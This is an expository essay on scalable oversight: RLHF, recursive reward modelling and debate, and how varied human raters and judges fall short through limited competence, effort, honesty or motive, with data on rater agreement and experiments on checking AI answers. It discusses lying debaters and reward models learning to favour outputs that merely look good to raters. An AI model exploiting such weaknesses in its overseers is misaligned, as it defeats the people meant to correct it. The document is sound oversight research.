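# Scalable oversight with imperfect and varied human supervisors

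## What oversight methods ask of people, and four ways people fall short

Scalable oversight is the attempt to supervise AI systems on tasks that people cannot easily judge unaided. Developers train most current AI systems partly on human judgments. People rate a system's output, and a training algorithm then adjusts the system towards work that people rate highly. This works less well when people cannot tell good work from bad, as with a long proof or computer code whose faults nobody can spot by reading, because training then favours whatever looks good. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, describes the usual strategy in its research agenda *Cognitive Science* as reducing hard problems to easier ones, on which human judgment is reliable.

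In this literature, a supervisor is any person whose judgment trains or checks an AI system. Supervisors are called raters when they give feedback on outputs and judges when they decide a debate between AI systems. The three best-known oversight methods are reinforcement learning from human feedback, recursive reward modelling and debate. Researchers usually describe these methods as if there were a single supervisor who pays attention, says what they think and wants the system to turn out well. In practice, many contractors, employees and users do the work, and they vary in how well they fit this description.

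### Learning from human feedback

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect more of a numerical reward. For many tasks, nobody can write a formula for the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) replaced the formula with people's comparisons, and trained programs to play Atari games and move simulated robots.

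Their method has three parts, which run at the same time. A rater watches two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, both as equal, or the pair as impossible to compare. The researchers dropped the pairs that raters couldn't compare. A reward model, a neural network trained to predict the raters' choices, scores every piece of behaviour. The program changes its policy, meaning its rule for choosing actions, to earn higher scores from the reward model. Raters then compare new clips produced by the new policy.

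Raters gave feedback on less than 1% of the program's interactions with its environment, and the reward model scored the rest. The contractors read a description of one or two sentences, then compared several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, spending three to five seconds on each pair. The reward model extends any habits in these quick judgments to all the interactions people never see. Developers of language models use the same loop with pairs of written answers instead of clips.

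The usual link between choices and scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two outputs, then

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% probability of being chosen. A gap of 1 gives the higher-scored option a 73% probability, and a gap of 2.2 gives it 90%. Christiano and colleagues compare this to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts who will win. Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable.

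Using the formula means making several assumptions about raters. One is that a single number captures everything that matters about an output. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) points out that people sometimes prefer a to b, b to c and c to a, because different qualities decide different comparisons, and no set of scores can reproduce that pattern. Another assumption is that raters' error rate falls toward zero as the gap between two outputs grows. Christiano and colleagues thought people make mistakes at a fairly constant rate even on easy pairs, so they added a 10% chance that the rater answers at random. With that correction, the predicted chance that a rater picks the better output never exceeds 95%, however obvious the choice.

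The most important assumption here is that all raters consult the same scores, since nothing in r(a) refers to the person choosing. Real raters differ in expertise, attention, values and consistency, according to the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026). A common fix multiplies the gap between scores by a number for each rater, β. A large β describes someone whose choices follow the scores closely, a β of zero describes someone who chooses at random, and a negative β describes someone who tends to pick the worse output. But using one number per person assumes that a rater is equally reliable on poetry and on tax law. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* also cites a proof that choices between pairs cannot identify hidden types of rater, and that identifying them requires rankings of three or more outputs.

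Despite these limits, the formula is what Nathan Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), calls a useful approximation that often works well. But when raters use a scoring scale differently, some spreading their scores widely and others keeping them close together, a pooled model fits an average rater who, in *PEBS* (2026), corresponds to none of the individual raters.

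### Recursive reward modelling

How good a reward model can be is limited by how well people can evaluate what they see. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) assume that for many tasks evaluating a result is easier than producing it. For tasks where even evaluation is too hard, they propose training AI agents to help. A user first trains one agent on a simple task by giving feedback. That agent then helps the user evaluate a second agent on a harder task, the second helps with a third, and so on.

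One example is an agent that writes fantasy novels. Reading a whole novel for each round of feedback would take the user far too long, so other agents summarise the plot, check the grammar, and report on how the characters develop and how the prose flows. Each of these jobs is simpler than writing a novel, and the user can train an agent for each with ordinary feedback. For an agent that writes research papers, a helper would check that the experiments were done correctly and that the paper reports them accurately.

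Human judgment enters at every level, since someone trains each helper and someone uses the helpers' reports to give the final verdict. As the chain grows, the person does a smaller share of the evaluation and each human judgment matters more. Leike and colleagues left open whether mistakes build up along the chain or fade. They also considered only "aligning a single agent to a single user", and set aside the question of whose preferences should count. With one user, the person who reads the plot summaries also trained the summariser. If a different rater had trained it, and had rewarded fluent summaries without reading the chapters, the person grading the novel would have no easy way to find out.

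### Debate

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed training AI systems by having them repeatedly play a zero-sum debate game. Two systems receive a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge reads the exchange and decides which system gave the most true and useful information.

In one example, two systems debate where a judge should go on holiday. One proposes Alaska and the other Bali, and the judge, who likes warm weather, leans towards Bali. The first system objects that the judge's passport will not arrive in time, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge never has to consider every destination, or even every argument about these two. If both systems are strong and choose their best arguments, the one exchange they have is evidence about how the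 others would have gone.

The proposal depends on the claim that lying in such a game is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues support it with a mathematical analogy, in which a simple procedure stands in for the judge and, with perfect debaters, can settle questions far harder than it could settle alone, but they leave the claim about people to be tested by experiment. Judging a debate is a smaller task than evaluating an answer directly, but it is still demanding. A judge who settled on Bali at the start, or on Alaska after the objection about the passport, would have decided too early. The judge must also rule against a side that has had one point refuted, even if that side made another point that was more moving, and many people may find this rule odd. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a model of the judge to decide most of the debates, so a judge's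 habits spread much as a rater's do.

Recent trials of debate with people have given mixed results. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% on their prior beliefs to 57.6% after a debate. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) stresses that exposing a flaw helps only if the judge recognises it as one.

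### From one fallible human to many

In 2018, Irving and colleagues worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, and mentioned majority votes and extra weight for better judges as possible remedies. A year later, Irving and Askell (2019) published *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, the first paper to make the supervisor its main subject. They argued that even if the machine learning worked perfectly, the outcome would still depend on whether people give good answers. People may answer badly, they wrote, because they are biased, lack specialist knowledge, or don't have time to do the calculation a question needs. The right answer can also depend on the community. For example, in a game of trust between strangers, how much money one ought to give back varies from place to place.

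They saw debate as an amplifier of the judge's tendencies. A judge who is biased but willing to adjust could end up with better answers than anyone could reach alone, while a judge who enjoys having a bias confirmed would train systems to confirm it. They guessed that debate works only when judges are above some threshold of ability, but admitted that this was only intuition and that they did not know which side of the threshold people fall on. They expected ability to vary a good deal between people. They thought training a very capable system might take thousands to tens of thousands of people and millions of short interactions. Even so, they wrote mainly about aligning AI to one individual, because they considered that hard enough.

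In 2026 a group that again included Irving, by then writing with colleagues at UK AISI, restated the concern. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, name five bottlenecks in human supervision:

- biased and context-sensitive judgment;
- plural and contested values;
- limited attention and throughput, meaning how much material a person can get through;
- limited counterfactual reasoning, meaning difficulty in working out what would have happened otherwise;
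- verification limited by expertise.

The list makes more allowance for fatigue and disagreement than the 2019 paper does, but it still covers only the problems of well-meaning people. It leaves out supervisors who know the right answer and report the wrong one. So does UK AISI's research agenda, which lists idiosyncratic priors, limited attention, biases, flawed reasoning and moral blind spots as the sources of systematic human error. A vocabulary for describing real supervisors needs to cover insincere ones too.

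### Competence, effort, honesty and motive

Competence is how often a supervisor would judge correctly when making a full effort. Irving and Askell describe a failure of competence in an informal debate about theoretical computer science. Even the layperson who had been in the room throughout picked the lying debater, because they had misunderstood the question. The honest debater didn't know this and so never corrected them. In a later debate on a different question, a judge could interrupt to ask questions, and every judge identified the honest side. Two informal debates prove little about debate in general, but they show that an attentive and sincere person can misjudge for lack of an explanation.

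A supervisor falls short on effort when they give a judgment less attention than it needs. For example, a rater might spend twenty seconds on a program when they could have found its bug in ten minutes. The rater need not be lazy, since the employer may have set the pace. *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment*, a workshop proposal by Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, mentions one common form, "satisficing", in which people stop looking once they have found something good enough.

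Honesty is whether a supervisor's report matches what they believe or prefer. Motive is what the supervisor wants, either from the task (money, an early finish, an employer's approval) or from the finished model. Someone with a large stake in how a model turns out may still report faithfully, and someone with no stake in it may misreport to please the person paying them. The way reports are pooled can also give supervisors a reason to misreport. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when people's preferences differ, the standard way of fitting a reward model can benefit raters who answer strategically, because each rater is in effect voting on what the model will do.

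Three tests help to tell the shortfalls apart when, for example, a rater has marked a faulty program as better than a sound one. If teaching the rater something would have changed the answer, the problem was competence. If more time or better pay would have changed it, the problem was effort. If the rater would have answered differently had the answer been unable to influence the model, the problem was honesty, because the rater was misreporting to get something they wanted from the model. Each problem needs a different remedy, and a remedy aimed at the wrong cause can be useless, as when a rater who lacks knowledge is offered a bonus for speed, or harmful, as when training makes a saboteur more effective.

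The hard case is a sincere partisan. A loyal supporter of a political party compares two answers about a tax proposal and chooses the one that makes the party look better. If the question was "which do you prefer?", the supporter answered truthfully. The choice reflects the supporter's values, so it may well stay the same after a lesson in public finance, with a longer deadline, or if the supporter learned that the developer would discard the answer. By these tests, the supporter does not fall short, and I think that is right. A developer who wanted a neutral model asked the wrong question, or asked too narrow a group.

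If the question is instead "which is more accurate?", the same choice can have several explanations. The partisan may believe the flattering answer but would drop it on seeing the budget figures, which is a matter of competence. The partisan may have skimmed both answers and gone by the party's name, which is a matter of effort. Or the partisan may know the answer is false and want the model to repeat it to millions of people, in which case they would choose differently if their choice didn't affect the model. Wanting the party to be right may also have shaped what the partisan believes. Their report is then sincere, and they would give the same one even if it had no influence on the model. If evidence could still change the belief, the tests class this as a lack of competence, although a motive caused it. If no evidence could, the tests do not settle how to class it.

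The tests also depend on the supervisor having an answer to report. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) treats this as a separate assumption, along with the assumptions that the rating task captures the preference and that pooling ratings recovers a true signal when raters disagree.

### Random and systematic error

With many supervisors, it also matters whether they make the same mistakes. Averaging their judgments reduces random errors, which are independent across supervisors, but not systematic errors, which many supervisors share on the same questions.

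Suppose 100 supervisors answer questions with two possible answers. Seventy are careful and right 90% of the time, 20 guess and are right 50% of the time, and 10 are hostile and always wrong. Their mean accuracy is 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0 = 73%. These accuracy figures don't show how much each group knows. A hostile supervisor has to know the right answer every time to always give the wrong one, so the ten least accurate supervisors are also the most competent. The guessers may not know the answers, or they may not be reading the questions.

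Another group of 100 people might all be right on the same 73% of questions and wrong on the rest. A developer who consults one person at random gets 73% accuracy from either group. In the mixed group, if the careful people and the guessers err independently, a majority vote of three people is right about 82% of the time, and a vote of all 100 is almost always right, since about 73 of them choose the right answer on a typical question. In the uniform group, accuracy stays at 73% however many people the developer consults, because they all get the same questions wrong.

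The two groups' choices train different reward models. In the mixed group, about 73% of the choices on any comparison favour the better output, which the Bradley–Terry formula turns into a score gap of about 1. The model still learns the right order, but with a smaller gap than the 2.2 that the careful people alone would have produced. In the uniform group, every choice on 27% of the comparisons favours the worse output. The model learns a large gap in the wrong direction on those comparisons, and the developer gets no warning from disagreement among the raters. Irving and colleagues made the general point in passing in 2018 that a model trained to reproduce human answers cannot go beyond its data "except by removing unsystematic errors".

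The ten hostile supervisors add a systematic error to the mixed group because they are all wrong together. Without them the mean would be 81%. They lose the vote only because they are few, and their ten coordinated votes would count for more on questions where the careful people are less sure. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers whether a large pool of raters dilutes the bias of a minority, in that case raters in distress, and gives a mathematical argument that a shared bias can survive pooling and reach the trained model. The numbers in the argument are illustrative, so it shows how the bias could reach the model but not how large the effect would be.

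Supervisors are most likely to make the same errors where supervision is hardest. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) notes that human researchers share biases, and that AI research agents share training data and often the same underlying network. Because of this, the paper says, an overall judgment of safety can fail badly even when no single piece of evidence behind it is wrong.

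In measurements, real supervisors fall somewhere between the two imaginary groups. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) collected judgments from 416 raters on 3,957 questions relevant to AI safety. Committees of three raters, working without AI help, were right on 62.5% of the questions, and the language model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on about 13% of the questions, but both were wrong on 22%. The committees were still right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong (12.7% of all the questions), and their errors correlated less with a model's (0.41) than Sonnet's errors did with those of Google's Gemini (0.60).

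## Disagreement between raters: error, taste or no opinion

Shi and colleagues could count errors because their questions had known answers. Most rating tasks have no answer key, including most comparisons of two chatbot replies, so developers check raters against one another instead. The agreement rate is the share of comparisons on which two people make the same choice. Two people guessing at random would agree 50% of the time with two options and 25% with four, so an agreement rate means little without that baseline.

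### How often raters agree

OpenAI reported agreement rates in three early papers on learning from human feedback. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), raters picked the best of four pieces of text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), they chose between two summaries. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) introduced InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. Its raters ranked four to nine answers at a time, and the researchers split each ranking into pairs. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) mostly used crowdworkers, people who take small paid jobs through online platforms, as raters.

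Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, compared the choices of 50 new participants with the labels in Anthropic's published data. Jha (2026), in *Whose Gold?*, analysed MultiPref, a dataset in which two crowdworkers and two screened experts judged each of 10,461 pairs and could call a tie. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated some of their own comparisons after three days.

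The last column of the table corrects for guessing with the formula κ = (agreement − chance) / (1 − chance). A κ of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and a κ of 1 means agreement is perfect. The chance figures assume that guesses fall evenly across the options.

| Source | Whose choices | Agreement | Chance | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* | Two raters | 38% and 46% (two tasks) | 25% | 0.17 and 0.28 |
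| Same | Two authors | 62% and 61% | 25% | 0.49 and 0.48 |
| *Learning to summarize from human feedback* | Two raters | 72% | 50% | 0.44 |
| Same | Two researchers | 73% | 50% | 0.46 |
| *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Two raters who supplied training data | 72.6% | 50% | 0.45 |
| Same | Two raters who did not | 77.3% | 50% | 0.55 |
| *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* | A researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% | 50% | 0.26 |
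| Wu | A new participant and the existing label | 56.1% | 50% | 0.12 |
| Jha | Two experts | 49.9% | 33% | 0.25 |
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | One person, three days apart | 68.0% | about 50% | 0.36 |

In 2019 the raters worked through a contractor whose system was set up for very fast answers, and they agreed much less than the researchers did. For the 2020 paper OpenAI trained its own raters and paid them by the hour, and the gap between raters and researchers almost disappeared. The task had also changed, so better working conditions may be only part of the reason.

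Researchers who knew exactly what they wanted from a summary agreed with each other only 73% of the time. When they discussed the comparisons first, they agreed about 95% of the time. Some of the original disagreement must have come from details that one of them had missed or read differently, although one person may also have persuaded another during the discussion. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, as one would expect if some of the raters' errors were random.

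Newer datasets often report Cohen's kappa, which uses the same formula but calculates chance agreement from how often each rater gives each label. Kappa can therefore be low even when raters almost always agree. In *PairPref* (2026), one person accepted all 200 items in a check and another accepted 199. They agreed 99.5% of the time, but their kappa was 0 because two people accepting items at those rates would agree just as often by chance.

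Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a weighted kappa of 0.890 on more than 40,000 comparisons, far above anything in the table. The weighting penalises large disagreements more than small ones, and they calculated the kappa after cleaning the data. They collected three to five ratings for each comparison and kept the three that agreed most. If even those three differed widely, they dropped the comparison, since it was probably "overly subjective" or the raters had missed something. Similar selection, together with extra reviews, raised the kappa for helpfulness from 0.465 to 0.706 in *HelpSteer2* (2024). Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, restored the discarded HelpSteer2 ratings and got a kappa of 0.389 for which answer raters preferred. They got 0.268 for MultiPref. Much of a high published kappa can therefore come from discarding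 ratings that disagree.

### Four reasons for a split

One MultiPref question asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One answer lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Two raters could disagree about which answer is better for several reasons. One may have made a mistake by missing a false statement in the long answer. They may like different amounts of detail. The instructions may have asked for the more "helpful" answer without specifying whether thoroughness counts. Or one rater may have no preference and would pick the other answer next week.

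The remedy for disagreement depends on its cause. Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, reviewed 132 publications and interviewed ten researchers who had worked on labelling projects. They recommend retraining or feedback when raters fail to follow instructions, and better instructions when the existing ones leave the answer open. They treat separately the case where an item contains too little information for anyone to label it. Managers often assume that all disagreement is error, and Harvey and colleagues cite a study in which managers responded by rejecting large amounts of work and refusing to pay for it, which does not fix an unclear question.

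Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried to find out how common each cause is. Raters had disagreed about which answer was better, with more than slight preferences involved, on 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. Three of the researchers then classified 50 such pairs from each dataset, and could give more than one cause for each:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
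| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

These classifications are researchers' guesses about why other people disagreed. They are based on small samples, and the researchers agreed only moderately with each other (κ of 0.59 and 0.58). Still, they attributed disagreement to differences of style far more often than to errors.

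Differences in values are harder to see in ordinary preference data. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Participants chose among replies written to express different values, such as a religious and a secular response to someone who is grieving. Their choices varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same prompts, their English replies leaned almost entirely towards secular values and self-expression. In 60–80% of cases, a set of four replies from one model contained no traditional reply, or none that stressed security. Raters who see only such sets cannot show that they would have preferred something else, and they may agree with each other because the replies don't differ in the values they disagree about.

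### Do raters have a preference to report?

*Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi et al., 2026) argues that developers have worked hard on how to combine ratings but have barely asked whether the ratings express preferences at all.

1. Ratings can teach a model what people value only if they measure preferences, so developers should check this before deciding how to combine them.
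2. People often answer questions on which they have no opinion, make up a preference on the spot, or understand the same question differently.
3. Alignment increasingly relies on ratings of the kind most exposed to these problems, such as judgments of harm or political neutrality.
4. The same problems appear in existing datasets.
5. The resulting errors lean in one direction, so averaging does not remove them.

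The second premise rests on sixty years of survey research. In a 1964 study, people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with their own earlier answers. Other experiments found that people choose differently when they hear "90% survival rate" than when they hear "10% mortality rate". Ghafouri and colleagues grant that raters probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better.

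People sometimes give different scores when they rate the same or nearly the same thing more than once. In PRISM, a dataset of scores for chatbot replies, 136 of 683 such pairs of scores from the same person differed by at least 15 points out of 100. One person scored an identical reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. In PluriHarms, where people score how harmful a request is, one person gave 100 to a request for help in defeating a reactor's safety systems and 0 to the same request in different words.

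They then sorted 44 PRISM cases in which the repeated item was identical, and attributed 25 of them to the rater having no opinion. This step is weaker because they distinguished "no opinion" from "made up on the spot" largely by asking whether the content gave anyone a reason to have an opinion. Given that test, it is unsurprising that they classed every inconsistent score for a generic greeting as "no opinion".

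As evidence for the fifth premise, they report that the less consistent half of PluriHarms raters gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. The scale could explain part of the link between consistency and higher scores, since a rater who gives every request 100 is perfectly consistent and also rates harm as high as possible.

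To test whether a rater has a stable opinion, a developer can ask the same question again later, reword it, swap the order of the answers, or check whether the rater takes a similar position on related items. None of these tests would reveal that two raters consistently interpret "helpful" differently, one as "informative" and the other as "comforting". Finding that out takes interviews or a statistical comparison of groups.

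The best objection is that statisticians can already model inconsistent raters. Besides the β for each rater, the Bradley–Terry model can include terms for the effects of wording or a tendency towards leniency. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that having no opinion, making one up and misreading the task call for different treatment, however many terms the model has. They are right about ordinary datasets, though they could have stressed more that one choice per person doesn't show whether raters disagree with each other or choose inconsistently. If 60% of choices favour answer a, perhaps 60% of raters always prefer a and 40% always prefer b, or perhaps every rater picks a with a probability of 60%. If the developer asks everyone twice, all the raters in the first case repeat their choice, compared with an expected 52% in the second. A richer model can use that difference only if someone collects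 the repeated answers. Harvey and colleagues cite a count in which 56 of more than 80,000 computational linguistics papers reported testing raters this way.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* is one of the few papers that asked people to judge the same comparisons twice. They chose the same side again 73.9% of the time when their first preference had been strong and 58.6% when it had been slight, so the researchers used only strong preferences to test models. Ten people and 75 comparisons are too few to establish how stable such choices are in general.

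Wu's experiment gives more dramatic but less direct evidence. On 200 occasions, after someone chose between two answers, Wu showed them the other answer on the next page as their choice and asked them to explain it. In 91% of cases, they didn't object. But some of the explanations fitted the answer they had really chosen, so some people may have remembered their choice and let the mistake pass.

It is still unclear whether removing inconsistent raters produces better models. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, leaving out the raters with lower agreement did not make the reward model more accurate.

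### What a reward model learns from a 60/40 split

Suppose 60% of raters always prefer short answers, 40% always prefer long ones, and nobody makes a mistake. A reward model trained on their choices with the Bradley–Terry formula would score a short answer higher than a long one by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. It would learn the same difference if every rater preferred short answers but chose the long one by mistake 40% of the time.

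Developers then usually train the model to maximise the reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original model, as the statistical review *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes. If the original model gives short and long answers equally often and the penalty has strength τ, the best policy multiplies the odds of a short answer by exp(0.4/τ), where 0.4 is the short answer's small lead in reward. The trained model then gives short answers 60% of the time with τ = 1 and 98% of the time with τ = 0.1. Developers use τ mainly to keep training stable, but it also affects how often the minority gets the long answers it prefers.

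Many developers also replace the individual ratings with the majority's choice before training. With a large panel, every label then favours the short answer, and the training data no longer include the 40% who disagreed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that standard reward models favoured one answer about as strongly when raters disagreed as when they agreed, even when training used every rating.

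Treating the 40% as noise would be sensible if raters were judging which of two sums is correct. For length, it means choosing to serve one group, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. The developer could instead, for example, train the model to ask how much detail the user wants or fit separate reward models.

### Hidden context and the Borda count

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines "hidden context" as anything that affects raters' choices but is missing from the reward model's input, such as a rater's income, a passing lapse of judgment, or the instructions the rater received. The paper proves that a standard reward model combines such choices by a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each output by the average probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to another output. The proof assumes unlimited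 data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair, and a model that can give any score to any output.

The rule can overturn a majority. Suppose the example also includes a very long answer, and the 60% rank the answers short, long, very long, while the 40% rank them long, very long, short. The short answer beats each of the others with 60% of raters, so it averages 60%. The long answer beats the short one with 40% of raters and the very long one with all of them, so it averages 70%. The reward model now ranks the long answer first, although most raters still prefer the short one to it and no rater ranks the very long one first. A later section discusses how raters can also gain under this rule by misreporting their preferences.

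The Borda count also does not reflect how much an answer matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises American school pupils on applying to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which help poorer students pay. The information is a small nuisance to them, but it may determine whether the poorer minority can afford college. Including it would therefore give the higher average benefit, even though the Borda count ranks leaving it out higher. They proved that no method using only comparisons can always recover the average benefit, because a comparison does not record how strongly someone feels. However, the standard method does rank outputs correctly when the hidden differences amount to random noise that affects every output alike.

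Their method predicts a range of scores for each output instead of a single number. They tested it on Anthropic's data, where raters had judged some pairs for helpfulness and others for harm. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful reply for 25% of prompts designed to trick a chatbot. One version of the new method, which scored each reply near the bottom of its predicted range, preferred the harmful reply for 13%. Its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A wide range shows a developer where judgments conflict, but not whether the cause is differing values, carelessness or raters answering different questions.

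### Reading an agreement rate

Two supervisors drawn at random agree about 60% of the time in each of three different groups. The first is the example population of 70 careful, 20 guessing and 10 hostile supervisors, if the careful people and the guessers err independently. In the second, everyone is sincere and attentive but right only 73% of the time, again with independent errors. In the third, nobody makes mistakes, but 73% like short answers and 27% like long ones. A developer who sees 60% agreement therefore cannot tell whether the supervisors lack competence, effort or honesty, or only have different tastes.

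Comparing groups of raters also does not show whether disagreement reflects error or taste. Jha looked at the 2,885 MultiPref pairs on which the two experts agreed with each other and so did the two crowdworkers. The experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners on 9.2% of these pairs. Experts may value different things, but error alone could also explain the result. If each of the four raters independently chose the better response 82% of the time, the figure would be about the same.

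High agreement can be worse than disagreement, because it gives researchers no reason to check the labels for errors. Anthropic told its crowdworkers that "lying isn't helpful", yet they often preferred replies with web links that did not work. Raters who all skip the same check will agree with each other, and the reward model will learn to favour replies with links whether or not the links work.

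## Competence: supervisors who cannot tell a right answer from a plausible one

Any crowdworker could have found the broken links by clicking on them. Raters miss other errors even when they try their hardest. They may lack the knowledge a question requires, may not see everything the AI did, or may weigh the evidence badly.

### Knowledge, access and bias

Suppose a rater who knows no Lojban, an invented language, must choose the better of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry". The translations differ in one word, *klaku* or *krixa*. An AI recommends the first, explaining that *klaku* means "cry" and *krixa* means "scream". The rater would have found the reverse explanation just as convincing. A dictionary would help, because the rater's problem is a lack of knowledge.

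In 2017, people training a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball watched videos of it and sometimes gave credit when the hand was only in front of the ball, because it looked as if the hand was holding it. They knew what grasping is, but they needed a second camera to see whether it had happened. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, distinguish this lack of access from the case where a rater can see everything, such as every line of a proof, and still can't tell whether it is correct.

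Bias is harder to isolate. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which an AI gave a wrong answer to a question about hearsay evidence and a participant tried to check it online. The participant found several exceptions to the hearsay rule that seemed to fit, saw nothing in favour of the other option, and became more confident in the wrong answer. A lawyer might have avoided the mistake, so lack of knowledge was part of the problem. But the participant also seems to have looked mainly for support for the AI's answer, a habit psychologists call confirmation bias. The participant might have reached a different verdict by doing the research before seeing the AI's answer.

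A single overall rating can hide all these failures. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), one group of annotators checked model outputs for specific types of error and another rated overall quality. The second group gave too little weight to factual errors. The paper also reports preliminary evidence that training on overall scores makes a model's answers more assertive.

### Knowing things the model doesn't

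In 2022, Bowman and colleagues reported in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* that people who could talk to a language model answered hard questions better than people alone or the model alone. They suggested that strategies such as cross-examining the model had helped. Recchia and colleagues went back to the transcripts and found that on MMLU, a test of factual knowledge, people sent more messages when they ended up with the wrong answer (5.6 on average) than with the right one (4.5), which doesn't fit this explanation well. In a repeat of the study with a stronger model, the averages were 5.8 and 3.6.

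Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answers to the rest. The evidence is indirect, since a hard question could cause both a long conversation and a wrong answer. The explanation also doesn't cover the study's other test, in which people had five minutes to answer questions about a story too long to read in that time. Conversation length made no difference in that test, and people with the model still did better than the model alone.

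Still, the suspected strategy can score higher than the person or the model alone, even if no one spots a flaw in the model's reasoning. Suppose a person feels sure of the answer to 40% of a set of four-option questions and is right about 90% of those. If the person guesses at the rest, they would score 51% overall. A model scores 70% on both kinds of question. If the person answers the familiar questions and copies the model on the rest, the pair scores 78% (0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.7).

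If a newer model scores 95%, the same strategy gives 93%, which is worse than copying all the model's answers. The person improves accuracy only on questions that they can answer and the model can't, and there are fewer of these each time models improve. On the 60% of questions that are unfamiliar, the person provides no oversight with either model.

### Two experiments on checking an AI's answers

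Recchia and colleagues then ran experiments with questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, subjects most people know very little about. Each question had two possible answers.

In the first experiment, 192 people recruited online answered four questions each. For each question, they estimated the probability that each answer was correct, questioned GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, and then revised their estimates. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Half the participants also read AI-written arguments for both answers. Half knew they could earn a £6 bonus if an AI that imitated their questioning became more accurate.

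Participants' accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, but they would have scored 75% by copying the model's direct answers. Those who read arguments for both sides scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others. Readers of both sides did better specifically when the model was wrong, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Knowing about the bonus had no detectable effect.

These results imply that participants reached the right answer 72 of the 192 times the model's direct answer was wrong, but missed it about 100 of the 576 times the model was right. In 20 of the 72 successes, the model happened to support the correct answer during the conversation. In another 40, participants got the model to contradict itself, pieced the answer together by asking in different ways, or both. Looking for contradictions would not expose a model that is consistently wrong.

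Recchia and colleagues called this experiment preliminary when they published the work at a conference in 2026. For the main experiment, they hired 106 freelancers in the United Kingdom, who each answered 48 questions over several weeks for $17.50 a question. The freelancers gave a first estimate, read an answer written by GPT-4, and gave a second estimate. They knew that the AI was usually but not always right (it was right on 75% of the questions). They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using AI, and gave a final estimate. Half of them received six AI-generated questions to guide their research. A separate group of ten people did the research without seeing any AI answers.

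| Group | Average accuracy | Standard deviation between people |
|---|---|---|
| Saw the AI's answer | 74% | 4 points |
| Saw the AI's answer and research questions | 73% | 6 points |
| Saw no AI answer | 73% | 12 points |
| Copying every AI answer | 75% | – |

The research questions did not help, perhaps because many of them were poor. For the problems the AI had got wrong, experts thought only 39% of its suggested questions would point a non-expert towards the right answer. Among the first 67 freelancers, those with the research questions did slightly worse than those without. The difference disappeared among the other 39 freelancers, who had clearer instructions and a $15 bonus for each correct answer.

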